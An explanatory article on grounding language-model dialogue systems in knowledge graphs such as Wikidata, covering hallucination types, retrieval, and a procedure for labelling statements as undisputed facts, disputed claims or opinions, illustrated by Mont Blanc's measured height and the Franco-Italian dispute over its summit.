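# Grounding language model dialogue in knowledge graphs and separating undisputed fact from opinion

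## What knowledge graphs and language models are, and what grounding means

A knowledge graph is a store of statements about the world in which named relations link entities such as people, places and films. A language model is a program that produces text by computing, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. A dialogue system can combine them by looking up statements in the graph that bear on the user's question and adding them to the model's input, which the model turns into an answer. People combine them because language models write fluently on almost any subject but sometimes state things that are false. A graph cannot hold a conversation, but a person or a program can check its statements one at a time.

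### Entities, relations and triples

The smallest statement in a graph is a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. Two triples about films look like this:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| X-Men 2 | directed by | Bryan Singer |
| Superman Returns | directed by | Bryan Singer |

Both rows end at the same entity, so they form a graph, not just a list. A program can start at X-Men 2, follow "directed by" to Bryan Singer, and then follow the same relation backwards to Superman Returns. This answers the question "What else did the director of X-Men 2 make?", which requires both triples. Such a chain is an answer path, and the part of the graph that a system fetches for one question is a subgraph.

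In their summer-school course *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, Jokinen and Traum (2026) write a graph as $K = (E, R)$, where $E$ is the set of entities and $R$ the set of relations. A triple $(e_h, r, e_t)$ consists of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. Their example is a graph of restaurants in Aqua City Odaiba in Tokyo. Some of its triples record which cuisine a restaurant serves, and others record that one cuisine is a subtype of another or that one place is part of another. With the subtype triples, a search for European food can find a restaurant that the graph lists only as Spanish, which it would otherwise miss.

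Real graphs are more complicated than the formula. *Barack's Wife Hillary* (2019), a paper on language models that draw on graphs, points out that some relations lead to a number or a date rather than an entity, that a fact can have properties, and that one entity can go by several names. Wikidata calls these extra properties qualifiers, and they can hold details such as the date of a fact or the name of someone who disputes it.

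Wikidata is the main open graph today. It opened in October 2012, and is hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation and edited by volunteers. BigDATAwire (2025) put it at about 116 million items ("item" is Wikidata's word for an entity) and about 16 billion triples, while Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase* gives more than 120 million items. A count in early 2025 found 1.65 billion statements. There are more triples than statements because the database breaks a single statement, with its qualifiers and sources, into several triples, and stores names and descriptions as triples too. About a third of the items describe scholarly articles, according to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, and these are now kept separate from the main graph. The part of Wikidata that is useful for everyday conversation is therefore much smaller than the total.

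The company Metaweb launched Freebase, an earlier open graph, in March 2007. Google bought Metaweb in 2010 and closed Freebase in 2016 after moving some of its data to Wikidata. Freebase still appears in research; for example, *Barack's Wife Hillary* drew its test questions from Freebase relations three years after the closure. Google's Knowledge Graph, which fills the information panels in its search results, launched in May 2012 and grew partly out of Freebase. In May 2020, Google said the graph held 500 billion facts about five billion entities, but the company has published no official account of how it works. Critics have complained that the panels often name no source. That is a serious gap for a dialogue system, because nobody can properly check a statement without its provenance, the record of where it came from.

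### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This is written $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, the probability of the token at position $t$ given all the tokens before it. Software then picks a token, usually one with a high probability, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives high probability to the tokens that came next in a huge body of text.

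A language model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from training alone, without looking anything up. The same parameters produce both its grammar and facts such as Barack Obama's date of birth. Because the model keeps no separate list of facts, it is hard to find one and correct it.

This procedure does not require the likely next token to make a true sentence. *Barack's Wife Hillary* gives an example from a small 2018 language model. The text describes Super Mario Land, a video game that Nintendo published as a launch title for its Game Boy. The model gave "PlayStation" a higher probability than the correct "Game Boy", although the full sentence appeared word for word in its training data. "PlayStation" fits the grammar and the subject, but it is wrong.

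That model was tiny by present standards, and a current one would have no trouble with the Game Boy. The difficulty moves to rarer facts. Jokinen (2024), in *The Need for Grounding in LLM-based Dialogue Systems*, lists three weaknesses of parametric knowledge: models learn facts poorly when these seldom occur in the training text, their information goes out of date, and nobody can tell which source a given statement came from. Omar, Mangukiya and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT versus Traditional Question Answering for Knowledge Graphs*, make a similar point about dates. A chat model can draw only on its training data, whereas a question-answering system for a graph translates the question into a query and gets the most recent entry. (The most recent entry may still be old, if no editor has touched it.)

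Missing or outdated facts are only some of the causes of false output. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts the causes by stage: the training data, the training itself, and generation, when an ambiguous prompt or the method of picking tokens can lead to errors. It mentions a case in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, received incomplete clinical prompts and produced fluent but entirely fabricated medical prescriptions. Nothing built into the model made it stop where information was missing, since some continuation is always more probable than the others.

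### Two kinds of hallucination

This kind of output is usually called hallucination. Lamba and colleagues define it broadly, as content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis. Research on dialogue with graphs mostly applies the narrower test of whether the sources the model received support what it wrote.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *RHO (ρ)*, illustrate the narrower test with a chat about X-Men 2. The graph contains the triple (X-Men 2, directed by, Bryan Singer), but the system's reply names Patrick Stewart as the director and adds "in 2004". Ji and colleagues call the wrong name an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the triple. The date is what they call an extrinsic hallucination, since neither the graph nor the earlier conversation confirms or contradicts it. They considered ChatGPT especially prone to this second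 kind.

An extrinsic claim can be true. If the reply had given 2003, the year the film came out, the date would still have been extrinsic on the same evidence. An answer can also pass the test and be false, as when the graph names the wrong director and the model repeats the name. So a low rate of hallucination in this narrow sense measures faithfulness to the graph, and measures truth only as far as the graph is right.

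The difference also affects how errors can be fixed. A program can catch the wrong director by comparing the reply with the triple. For the unconfirmed date, the builders must choose between looking for more evidence and having the system drop the detail. Dropping every such detail is safe, but it also removes many true ones, because graphs have large gaps. *Barack's Wife Hillary* found links missing from Wikidata even for Super Mario Land, whose entry was not connected to the one for side-scrolling games, although the first sentence of the game's encyclopedia article gives that genre.

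### Three senses of grounding

Researchers commonly call the remedy "grounding," but they use the word for at least three different things. Jokinen, who works on robots that talk with people, distinguishes between them.

Conversational grounding means building a shared understanding of what the conversation is about. In Jokinen's example, a robot has listed some restaurants, and the user asks about "the last one". The user means To the Herbs, which the robot has just mentioned, but the system picks Pesche Doro, the last item in its database list. Even if every fact in the database is correct, the answer will be about the wrong restaurant. Asking the user which restaurant they mean would help.

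Visual grounding links words to things a robot can perceive. A robot told to pick up a cup has to connect the word "cup" with a particular object in front of its camera.

Knowledge grounding ties what a system says to a source that someone can check, such as a graph or a collection of documents. From here on, "grounding" alone means knowledge grounding. Conversational grounding still matters, because a system that misreads "the last one" will look up the wrong entity, and even an accurate triple about that entity won't help the user.

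### Retrieval and the early systems

The most common way to ground a model's answers in a source is retrieval-augmented generation, which Jokinen traces to a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues. The system first identifies the important concepts and the user's intent in the message. It turns these into a search query and retrieves matching material, which may be passages from documents or triples from a graph. The model then generates a reply from this material, the user's message and the conversation so far. Its parameters don't change, so an editor can update the source without retraining the model.

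An earlier design built the graph into the model itself. In *Barack's Wife Hillary*, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence presented the knowledge graph language model. It keeps a small local graph of the entities that the text has mentioned so far, together with their facts, and it produces each token in stages:

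1. The model computes whether the next token should be an ordinary word, the name of a new entity, or the name of an entity related to one already in the text.
2. For a related entity, it selects a parent entity from the local graph, then one of the parent's relations, then the entity at the other end.
3. It produces the token from the ordinary vocabulary plus all the known names of the selected entity, so it can copy a rare name or a date straight from the graph.
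4. If the entity is new to the text, the model adds it and its facts to the local graph.

After the words "published by", for instance, the model selects Super Mario Land as the parent, follows the relation "publisher" to Nintendo, and copies "Nintendo" into the sentence.

The researchers trained it on 600 Wikipedia articles, about two million tokens, with links from the text to Wikidata. They measured perplexity, a score that falls as a model gives more probability to the real text. The new model scored 44.1, against 74.8 for a strong ordinary model trained on the same text. A version of the new model that could copy the names of entities but did not use the relations between them scored 76.1. So the gain came from the relations, and copying names contributed little by itself.

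They also gave the models unfinished sentences such as "Barack Obama was born on" and checked the first token each model produced. The table shows the percentage of these tokens that were correct for three of the six relations they tested, along with the average across all six. GPT-2 here is the small version of OpenAI's 2019 model, which was trained on more than eight million documents.

| Relation | GPT-2 | Graph model, correct entity supplied | Graph model, automatic entity linking |
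|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 14 | 94 | 85 |
| Date of birth | 8 | 65 | 61 |
| State in which a city lies | 62 | 9 | 4 |
| Average of all six | 15.3 | 38.5 | 29.3 |

In the row about cities, the facts were in the graph, but the model did badly because it selected the wrong relation. For example, it completed "St. Louis is a city in the state of" with "Oldham". Storing the right triple is evidently not enough if the model selects a different one.

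In the best-known result, the researchers changed Obama's date of birth in the graph from 4 August 1961 to 21 March 2013, and the model's three most probable tokens changed from "August", "4" and "1961" to "March", "21" and "2013". This is one edited fact, not a systematic test, but it shows the appeal of the approach, which is that editing the graph can change the output without retraining. It also shows the danger, because the new date was false and the model still reproduced it.

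The design needed training text in which every mention of an entity had a link to the graph, and such text is scarce. Three years later, Ji and colleagues used an easier method. They started with a general-purpose language model and added the triples to its input as text, though they still added numerical representations of the graph's entities inside the model.

*To Err Is Robotic; to Earn Trust, Divine* (Wilcock and Jokinen, 2023) compares ChatGPT with robots that answered questions about restaurants and hotels from a knowledge graph. Jokinen and Traum cite the paper for an error in which a list of restaurants on the Tokyo waterfront turned out to refer to restaurants in San Francisco. Jokinen sorts the errors in such dialogues into several types. False implications lead the user to assume something untrue. Ontological errors come from missing knowledge of how things in the world are related,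 for example that Spanish food is European food. Theory of Mind errors arise when the user and the system understand the situation differently, for example when they disagree about what "the last one" refers to.

Jokinen argues that retrieval can deal with false implications and ontological errors, but not with Theory of Mind errors, for which the system needs some model of what the user has in mind. That seems right, but the summary gives no error rates and concerns the ChatGPT of 2023, so it is better evidence of which errors to look for than of how often a current model makes them. The graph systems also made ontological errors, and Jokinen's proposed remedy requires someone to add taxonomies and locations to the graph.

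Jokinen and Traum draw a stronger contrast, saying that a language model represents how people talk about the world, while a graph represents the entities and relations that make up the world. This overstates what graphs represent, because many of Wikidata's facts come from Wikipedia articles and so also began as something a person wrote. A graph does store each statement separately, at best with its source, but sources differ in quality. *Should robots indicate the trustworthiness of information from knowledge graphs?*, a demonstration with social robots, addresses whether a robot should tell the user outright when a fact's provenance is weak or convey it through tone of voice and facial expression. Jokinen and Traum's August 2026 course still lists "facts and opinions" as an issue to discuss.

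### The steps of a grounded system

To build a system that keeps facts and opinions apart, the builder must decide before the first conversation which statements are undisputed facts and which are disputed claims or opinions, then record them in the graph with their sources and any disagreement. When a user says something, the system has to match the words to entities and retrieve the right subgraph. The model then has to use what it receives. It may fail to do so, particularly in a knowledge conflict, where the retrieved facts and its parametric knowledge give different answers. The builder has to decide in advance how the system resolves such conflicts, allowing for the possibility that the graph is wrong. The wording of the answer should let the user tell a settled fact from a view attributed to someone. The system then checks the draft against the graph and should decline to answer if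 the evidence is too weak. Finally, the builder has to test the whole system on real conversations, because an early mistake, such as linking a name to the wrong restaurant, can pass through all the later steps unnoticed.

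## Deciding whether a statement is an undisputed fact, a disputed claim or an opinion

To label a statement, a builder has to decide whether evidence could settle it and whether the sources competent to judge it agree. The answers to these two questions can differ.

The statement that Mont Blanc's summit stood at 4,807.47 metres in September 2026 is an undisputed fact, because surveyors can measure the height and nobody has published a different figure. The statement that the summit belongs to France is a disputed claim, because France and Italy interpret the relevant treaties and maps differently. The statement that Mont Blanc is the finest climb in the Alps is an opinion, because no measurement or document could settle which climb is the finest.

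There are four possible combinations of answers, though, and only three labels:

| | Wide agreement | Disagreement, or too little evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence can settle it** | The Earth revolves around the sun | The summit of Mont Blanc belongs to France |
| **Evidence alone cannot settle it** | Genocide is wrong | The US should have a $15 minimum wage |

Both statements in the bottom row count as opinions here because they are judgements of value or policy. A dialogue system should talk about the two differently, so it is worth storing the answer on agreement for opinions too.

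The top row includes false statements. "The Earth is flat" is checkable, and the competent sources agree that it is false, so the undisputed fact is that the Earth is not flat.

### Why a single line between fact and opinion fails

Schools usually teach students to divide statements into facts and opinions. The philosopher John Corvino argues in *The Fact/Opinion Distinction* (2015) that this distinction has no clear meaning and that people should stop using it.

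Corvino starts with pairs of statements that most people sort without trouble. "There is beer in my refrigerator" goes under fact, and "Wine tastes better than beer" under opinion. That the Earth revolves around the sun is a fact, and that an omnipotent God created it is an opinion. But when Corvino asks people for the rule they are using, they get stuck, and the rules they do suggest fail:

- *Facts are true.* There may be no beer in the refrigerator, and most people think it is true that genocide is wrong.
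- *Facts are concrete.* Then mathematics contains no facts.
- *Facts are uncontroversial.* Then the Earth's motion around the sun is a fact for modern Europeans but was not one for medieval Europeans.
- *Facts can be proved.* One person accepts a proof of God's existence that another rejects, so this also depends on the audience.

Corvino argues that people mix up several other distinctions: belief versus reality, subjective (dependent on somebody's mind) versus objective, and describing the world versus evaluating it. For example, "God created the Earth" describes something without evaluating it. It is also objective, since whether it happened doesn't depend on what anyone believes. People still call it an opinion, apparently because nobody can settle it.

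He then revises the distinction as best he can: a statement of fact has objective content and is well supported by the available evidence, while a statement of opinion either has subjective content or is not well supported.

These definitions already contain both of the builder's questions, since "objective content" is close to checkability and "good support" is close to agreement among competent sources. But because the definition of opinion uses "or", it covers both a preference for wine and an unsolved scientific problem, although more research could settle only the scientific problem. It also covers false statements such as "The Earth is flat", which has no good support, even though Corvino points out that some factual claims are false. A system that followed these definitions would label both refuted claims and matters of taste as opinions.

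Other philosophers also doubt that a single criterion can separate fact from opinion. In *Fact and Opinion*, Hutchins and Kelley (2023) conclude that the terms have several dimensions, as do the names of natural kinds (groupings found in nature, such as species). *Facts vs. Opinions* (2022), a paper on teaching philosophy, goes further and recommends scrapping the distinction, because students who think of moral claims as "just opinions" don't try to argue about them.

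Someone building a dialogue system can answer the objection about audiences fairly well by naming the sources whose agreement counts and recording the date. The label then becomes "astronomers agree on this as of 2026", which can itself be checked. A medieval builder who did this would still have labelled the Earth's motion wrongly, because any labelling scheme is limited by the evidence available at the time.

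The objection about morality is harder to answer. Corvino notes the strong intuition that genocide would be wrong whatever anyone believed, and many philosophers hold that moral claims are objective. The builder can stay neutral on whether they are, because "opinion" as defined here means only that evidence alone does not settle the matter. But users don't know this definition, so if a system tells them that the wrongness of genocide is "an opinion", they will take this to mean that it is a matter of taste, which is the use of the word that Corvino complains about. It seems better to keep "opinion" as a label inside the graph and leave it out of the answers.

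### How well people sort statements

Two American surveys give reason to doubt that builders can rely on ordinary annotators for labels, or on users to recognise opinions.

For Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018), 5,035 US adults sorted five factual statements, five opinions and two borderline statements. They labeled each one a factual statement, whether or not they thought it was accurate, or an opinion statement, whether or not they agreed with it. Pew counted a statement as factual if evidence could prove or disprove it, and all five factual statements were true. A majority got at least three out of five right in each set, which is only a little better than guessing, and roughly a quarter got most or all of them wrong.

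*Fact-opinion differentiation* (Mettler and Mondak, 2024) analysed a March 2019 YouGov survey of 2,500 people. The survey repeated Pew's ten clear statements and added two, one of which was false. For some of the statements, the table shows the percentage of respondents who sorted each one correctly.

| Statement | Correct label | Pew, 2018 | Mettler and Mondak, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health care costs per person are the highest in the developed world | Factual | 76 | 78 |
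| Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid are the largest part of the federal budget | Factual | 57 | 51 |
| The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old | Factual (and false) | not asked | 26 |
| Abortion should be legal in most cases | Opinion | 80 | 73 |
| Democracy is the greatest form of government | Opinion | 69 | 58 |
| Diversity helps make America great | Opinion | not asked | 48 |

Respondents classified an average of 59.9% of the twelve statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Mettler and Mondak stress that 45.7% of respondents did no better than chance, meaning that they got six or fewer right. If everybody had guessed, about 61% would have scored that low, so respondents did know something, but not much.

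The worst result was for the false statement about the Earth's age. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many respondents thought something like "those people are wrong, but they're entitled to their opinion". That is plausible and fits Pew's finding that people who mislabelled a true factual statement as an opinion mostly disagreed with it. But the 26% also depends on how "opinion" is defined. Under Corvino's definition, a claim with no good evidence behind it is an opinion, so the other 74% were right.

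More people recognized the statement about abortion as an opinion than did so for the one about democracy. My guess, a common one for surveys like this, is that popular values look like facts, though nobody tested that explanation. The poor score on the federal budget suggests that lack of knowledge matters too.

Party loyalty accounts for part of the error. In Pew's survey, 89% of Democrats but only 63% of Republicans correctly labelled as factual the statement that Barack Obama was born in the United States. Democrats were more likely than Republicans (37% against 17%) to mislabel as factual the opinion that the economy needs a $15 minimum wage. Mettler and Mondak found that education and political knowledge mostly reduced errors that looked like guessing, but not partisan errors. So hiring well-informed annotators won't remove partisan labels, and a builder who relies on annotators should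 at least recruit them from more than one political camp.

Some critics reject sorting statements into facts and opinions altogether. Econlib's *Hopefully you can't separate facts from opinions…* criticizes journalists on the left and the right for accepting Pew's two categories uncritically. Mettler and Mondak defend the categories but concede one point to a critic. Pew counted as factual the statement that the Islamic State had lost "a significant portion" of its territory in 2017, and people can reasonably differ about what is significant.

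### What automatic classifiers measure

Programs can do part of the sorting. CheckThat!, a yearly competition for fact-checking tools, has included a task in which teams' programs label single sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. The score is macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives both labels equal weight, so a program gains little by always choosing the more common one. In 2024 the team HYBRINFOX came first in English with 0.74, using a small language model and a lexicon of vague and subjective words. In 2025 the organisers added languages without supplying training data for them, and AI Wizards came first in one of these, Greek, with only 0.51.

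Those systems used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do. The meaning of the label matters more to a builder. The task is to decide whether a sentence expresses its writer's personal view. "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old" and "The summit of Mont Blanc belongs to France" do not, so both would count as objective. Even a perfect classifier would only help determine whether a statement can be checked, and the builder would still have to find out whether the competent sources agree on it.

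A sentence can express a feeling and still contain a checkable claim. In "Sadly, Mont Blanc has lost 29 centimetres since last year", "sadly" expresses a feeling, but a surveyor can check the change in height. A system that discards the whole sentence as subjective misses that claim.

The builder could try using a large language model on both questions, and it would be useful for drafting labels, but the builder should not count it as one of the competent sources. When a model generates a claim from parametric knowledge that experts agree, nobody can trace which experts agreed or when.

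### A decision procedure

The two questions work only on a statement that is clear enough to judge, so some preparation comes first.

1. Split the sentence into atomic claims. "Mont Blanc, the finest climb in France, is 4,807 metres high" contains a ranking, a location and a measurement, and each needs its own label.
2. Fix the meaning and the date. Replace vague words with numbers where possible: the Islamic State had lost 95% of its territory by the end of 2017, according to the figure Mettler and Mondak cite. Corvino's example "The current US president is a Democrat" was true when he published it in 2015 and is false in 2026.
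3. Test checkability. Suppose both sides had all the relevant measurements and documents, and accepted whatever the established methods of the field made of them. If they could still reasonably disagree, the claim is an opinion. Record who holds it and how widely people share it.
4. Name the competent sources, and do so before looking at their answers.
5. Test agreement. If the sources agree that the claim is true, it is an undisputed fact. If they agree that it is false, record it as false. If they disagree, or the evidence is too thin for a verdict, it is a disputed claim.
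6. Record the date of the decision and what would reopen it, such as a new survey or a court ruling.

A claim that nobody has put through these steps should have its own label, such as "not assessed". If the builder marks unexamined claims as disputed, users will hear about disagreements that don't exist.

### Hard cases

A scientific consensus can count as undisputed fact despite a few dissenters. Geologists put the Earth's age at about 4.5 billion years, while some creationists, including a handful with scientific degrees, say it is a few thousand. If agreement had to be unanimous, hardly any fact would be undisputed, so the builder has to tolerate some dissent. No particular percentage of dissenters makes a claim disputed. A more useful test is whether the dissenters have produced evidence that other specialists in the field still think they need to explain. Young-Earth creationists have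 not, so the age of about 4.5 billion years is an undisputed fact.

The test can also work in a minority's favour. When Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, most geologists rejected the idea, and the profession accepted it only in the 1960s. But Wegener had pointed to matching fossils and rock formations on opposite sides of the Atlantic, which his opponents had to explain. A builder in 1930 who considered this evidence, and not only how many geologists held each view, would have marked the claim as disputed.

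Corvino's list includes the forecast "A Democrat will win the presidency in 2016", which people in 2015 classified as opinion. It was a checkable claim, and the election proved it false in November 2016. Until then the evidence was insufficient, so the right label was "disputed claim" with an expiry date. Other forecasts can be treated as undisputed facts. Astronomers agree that there will be a total solar eclipse on 2 August 2027, so a system has no reason to hedge about it.

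Forecasts that depend on a policy are harder to settle. One of Pew's borderline statements was that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism in the US. If no government tries the policy, there may never be enough evidence to resolve the claim, and it will stay disputed.

"Genocide is wrong" is a moral judgement that nearly everyone accepts. It is still an opinion in the technical sense, because evidence can show that thousands of people died in Darfur but can't by itself show that killing them was wrong. The stored answer on agreement lets the system affirm the judgement plainly, without adding "some people believe" or looking for someone to argue the other side. It is also an undisputed fact that genocide is a crime under international law.

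Sources can disagree about a claim because they define a word differently. Lamy (2026), in *Le mont Blanc mesure officiellement 4807, 47 mètres*, calls Mont Blanc the highest mountain in Europe. Euronews' *Mont Blanc* (2026) calls it "Western Europe's highest peak", and the German broadcaster DW describes it as the highest in Europe outside the Caucasus. All three would presumably give the same heights for Mont Blanc and for Mount Elbrus, the higher peak in the Caucasus, but they differ over where Europe ends.

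Bradley Allen and Paul Groth call such cases "metalinguistic disagreement". They suspect that evaluators sometimes count a factual error when a language model contradicts a knowledge graph only because the two use a word differently. Step 2 resolves the Mont Blanc case by replacing the ambiguous claim with two undisputed statements, that Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe excluding the Caucasus and that it is not the highest in Europe including the Caucasus.

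### Who counts as competent

Competence depends on the claim. Surveyors are competent to measure a mountain, but their training gives them no special authority over what a treaty means. To decide who is competent, it helps to ask what someone would need to know, or be able to do, to find out that the claim is wrong. The builder should choose the sources before reading their answers, because otherwise it is easy to decide that anyone who disagrees isn't an expert, which would make any consensus look unanimous.

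A party to a dispute can be an excellent source for its own position, but its word can't settle the dispute. Sources that repeat the same original should count as one. Lamy, Euronews and La Télé's *Mont Blanc* (2026) all report a height of 4,807.47 metres from one announcement of one survey. A program that counts matching sources would count that survey three times and be too confident in the height.

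Using too broad a list of sources leads to false balance, in which a weakly supported view gets as much weight as a well-supported one. A system makes this error if it treats geologists and creationists as two schools of thought on the age of the Earth. If the list is too narrow, the system may present a disputed claim as settled, which is false certainty. For example, if a builder loads only French maps into the graph, the system will state that Mont Blanc's summit is French without mentioning the dispute.

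A passing remark can also present a disputed claim as fact. La Télé, a Swiss regional broadcaster, mentions in its report on the height that the summit lies on the border between France and Italy, which is Italy's position. The reporter probably did not mean to take sides, but a program that extracts triples from news would still record the border as a fact.

Wikipedia's editors face the same problem, and their neutrality rules require them to give each view space according to its standing in reliable sources. Such a rule guards against false balance only if the list of reliable sources is sound.

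### Mont Blanc's height

On 14 October 2026 the chamber of surveyors of Haute-Savoie, the French department at the foot of the mountain, announced that its September survey had measured the summit at 4,807.47 metres. This was 29 centimetres lower than in 2025 and 1.88 metres higher than in 2023, as Lamy reports. The chamber's first survey, in 2001, measured 4,810.40 metres, according to La Télé.

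The measured height changes because surveyors include the cap of snow and ice on top of the rock, which grows and shrinks with snowfall, wind and temperature. The rock underneath reaches 4,792 metres, according to DW, so "How high is Mont Blanc?" has at least two correct answers, and the usual one changes from year to year. To be undisputed, a statement of the height has to include the date and specify that the figure includes the ice.

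Comparisons between years need more care than the figures themselves. Euronews reported in a headline that the summit "grows", which is true compared with 2023 but false compared with 2025. Lamy notes that the new figure is 27 centimetres above the classic one of 4,807.2 metres, which the Vallot cousins obtained in the 1890s. But the Vallots' measurement was accurate only to about half a metre, so these two figures can't establish whether the summit has risen since then. That question is still checkable, and each measurement is undisputed as a record of what the surveyors found.

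### Who owns the summit

The dispute over the summit of Mont Blanc goes back to 1860, when the Treaty of Turin transferred Savoy to France. According to Internazionale's *Monte Bianco, una disputa ad alta quota* (2026), which introduces a television film on the subject, France and Italy still disagree about which country a baby born on the summit would be born in.

IGN, France's national mapping agency, set out the arguments in two notes to prepare French officials for talks with Italy. Under an 1861 convention, the new border would follow the existing limit between Savoy and Piedmont. According to a record of 1862, it also followed "the great chain of the Alps". Italy takes this to mean the watershed, the line that separates the streams flowing down each side. The watershed runs over the summit, so each country would own half. Italy also relies on the map that accompanied the convention.

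IGN answers in *Frontière italienne* (2015) that the text of a treaty takes precedence over its map, with rare exceptions. It adds that the line on the map doesn't follow the watershed anyway, because it passes south of the summit over a lower peak, Mont Blanc de Courmayeur. France prefers to rely on a 1796 treaty, which drew the border through the points furthest forward on the Piedmont side and so would leave the whole summit in France. This argument is weakened by the treaty having lapsed in 1814, as IGN acknowledges.

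From the late nineteenth century until about 2010, French officials also read "the great chain" as the military crest, the line from which a defender can see the whole slope below. By 2015 IGN's experts had noticed that this reading would cause trouble along the rest of the border. They proposed to accept the watershed as the border everywhere except around Mont Blanc, where old maps placed the summit on the western side. They also warned that keeping the old position would look inconsistent to more and more map users.

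These documents are French, so they give Italy's case secondhand. Their concessions to Italy are more credible, and according to both, a book by Paul Guichonnet and other published work on the question favour Italy. France has regarded the matter as closed since a meeting in 1999, but Italy has not. IGN wrote *Frontière italienne* (2020) because Italy had proposed a new meeting for April of that year.

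The checkability test is hard to apply to ownership, since both governments already have the documents and still disagree. But a claim of ownership isn't an opinion, because lawyers have established methods for interpreting treaties, and a court that both countries accepted could use them to reach a verdict. Like the dispute over "Europe", this one depends on the meaning of a phrase, but here a builder can't write out one border for each reading and call both true, because only one of them can be the legal border. So "The summit belongs to France" and "The border runs over the summit" are both disputed claims. It is an undisputed fact that French official maps place the summit in France, and another that Italy rejects this.

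### Whether it is the finest climb in the Alps

Evidence also bears on an opinion, such as a ranking that puts Mont Blanc first. The first ascent took place on 8 August 1786, and a guide could add figures for the route's length, its difficulty and the number of people on it. Two climbers could accept all of these facts and still disagree about the ranking, because one cares about history and the other wants to be alone. Even if every guide in Chamonix ranked Mont Blanc first, the ranking would still be an opinion, and the graph would gain only the checkable fact that these guides rank it first.

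## Building a graph that records sources and disagreement

A builder who has sorted statements into undisputed facts, disputed claims and opinions has to record the result, and a bare triple has no room for it. It is tempting to skip this work and let the system assert whatever it finds in the graph. The argument for doing so goes roughly like this:

1. Adding a triple to a graph means claiming that it is true.
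2. Editors add only triples that are true and undisputed.
3. A triple contains everything the user needs to understand the claim correctly.
4. Therefore the system may assert any triple it retrieves.

The most common format for triples is the Resource Description Framework (RDF), which W3C, the web's main standards body, maintains. Under W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), an asserted triple is a claim that the relationship holds, and a graph is a claim that all its asserted triples are true. Wikidata, by contrast, records what sources have claimed. Its help page *Help:Ranking* describes it as a secondary database "rather than a primary database of facts". An editor may enter a statement that a source makes even if the statement is false.

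Even a true triple can be incomplete. (Mont Blanc, height, 4,807.47 metres) has no date, and (Mont Blanc summit, country, France) leaves out Italy's objection. Neither triple records who made the claim.

Whether editors add only true and undisputed triples is an empirical question, and researchers have counted several things that bear on it.

### How much is wrong or missing

*A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) compared 311 weekly copies of Wikidata from October 2014 to January 2021. It found 76.5 million statements that editors had removed and not put back, and 10 million that editors had kept but marked as deprecated, meaning wrong or superseded. Wikidata had about 1.15 billion statements at the time.

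Dividing one number by the other would not give an error rate, because editors removed many statements while tidying up. About 28% of the removals involved duplicate entries that editors had merged, and 61.5% of the removed dates were added back in a different format. About 90% of the deprecated statements used five relations, four of them astronomical measurements such as a star's distance from Earth. Neither count includes false statements that no editor has noticed.

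Shenoy and colleagues also tested statements against Wikidata's rules, such as the rule that only a person, an animal, a fictional character or something similar can have an occupation. The subject was of the wrong type in 0.08% of statements under mandatory rules and 0.76% under ordinary rules. These figures are low partly because statements that broke the rules had been removed. Of the removed statements covered by a mandatory rule of this kind, a third had broken it. But a false birthplace passes the test as long as it is a place. Some violations also come from a flawed rule rather than a false statement. For example, the relation "towards" was meant for transport stops, but editors had also used it to record which way blood flows in a vein.

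DBpedia, a graph that programs extract from Wikipedia, does worse on a similar test. In *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026) checked about 600,000 of its triples and found, for instance, one that listed "Baghdad" as the occupation of the physician Ibn al-Tilmidh. For a random sample of 1,000 entities, averaged over subject areas, 43% of triples passed, 14% contradicted the expected types, and 43% had no contradiction but lacked the type information for a full check. The 14% isn't an error rate, because the check also rejected (Parker Dam, river, Colorado River), although the dam is on that river.

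Andrade and colleagues then used the check as a filter. When they tested it against hand-labelled triples, up to 98% of the triples it kept were good, and it kept about three quarters of the good ones. Losing the rest seems acceptable for a dialogue system, since saying "I don't know" usually does less harm than asserting something false.

Gaps are even harder to measure. If the graph links one person to another as a spouse but has no link back, a triple may be missing or the existing one may be wrong, and a program can't tell which. Coverage is also very uneven. *SQuIREL* (Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão, 2026) scored Wikidata's entries for oil paintings on features such as references, qualifiers and links to other entries. It classed 48% of the entries for Brazilian paintings as thin stubs, but none of those for French paintings. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research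 on Wikidata's gaps, concludes that their scale and causes are still poorly understood. A system should therefore treat a missing triple as unknown rather than false.

References can also be missing or fail to support the statement. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) found 53 statements about the Czech president Václav Havel that lacked a reference although Wikidata's rules require one. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) found that the accessible cited sources did not support about 27% of the claims it examined in the body of Wikipedia biographies. That figure is for Wikipedia's text, not Wikidata's statements, but it shows why someone still has to read a recorded source to check that it supports the statement.

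### What a Wikidata statement can record

Wikidata's designers dealt with the missing date, source and dissent by giving every claim its own point in the graph, called a statement node. The item links to the node, and the node links to the value and to everything else recorded about the claim. An editor could enter Mont Blanc's height like this:

| Part of the statement | What it is for | Example |
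|---|---|---|
| Main triple | The claim itself | Mont Blanc, height, 4,807.47 metres |
| Qualifiers | When, where and how the claim holds | Date: September 2026; method: survey including the ice cap |
| References | Where the claim comes from | The surveyors' announcement of 14 October 2026 |
| Rank | Which value editors consider best | Preferred |

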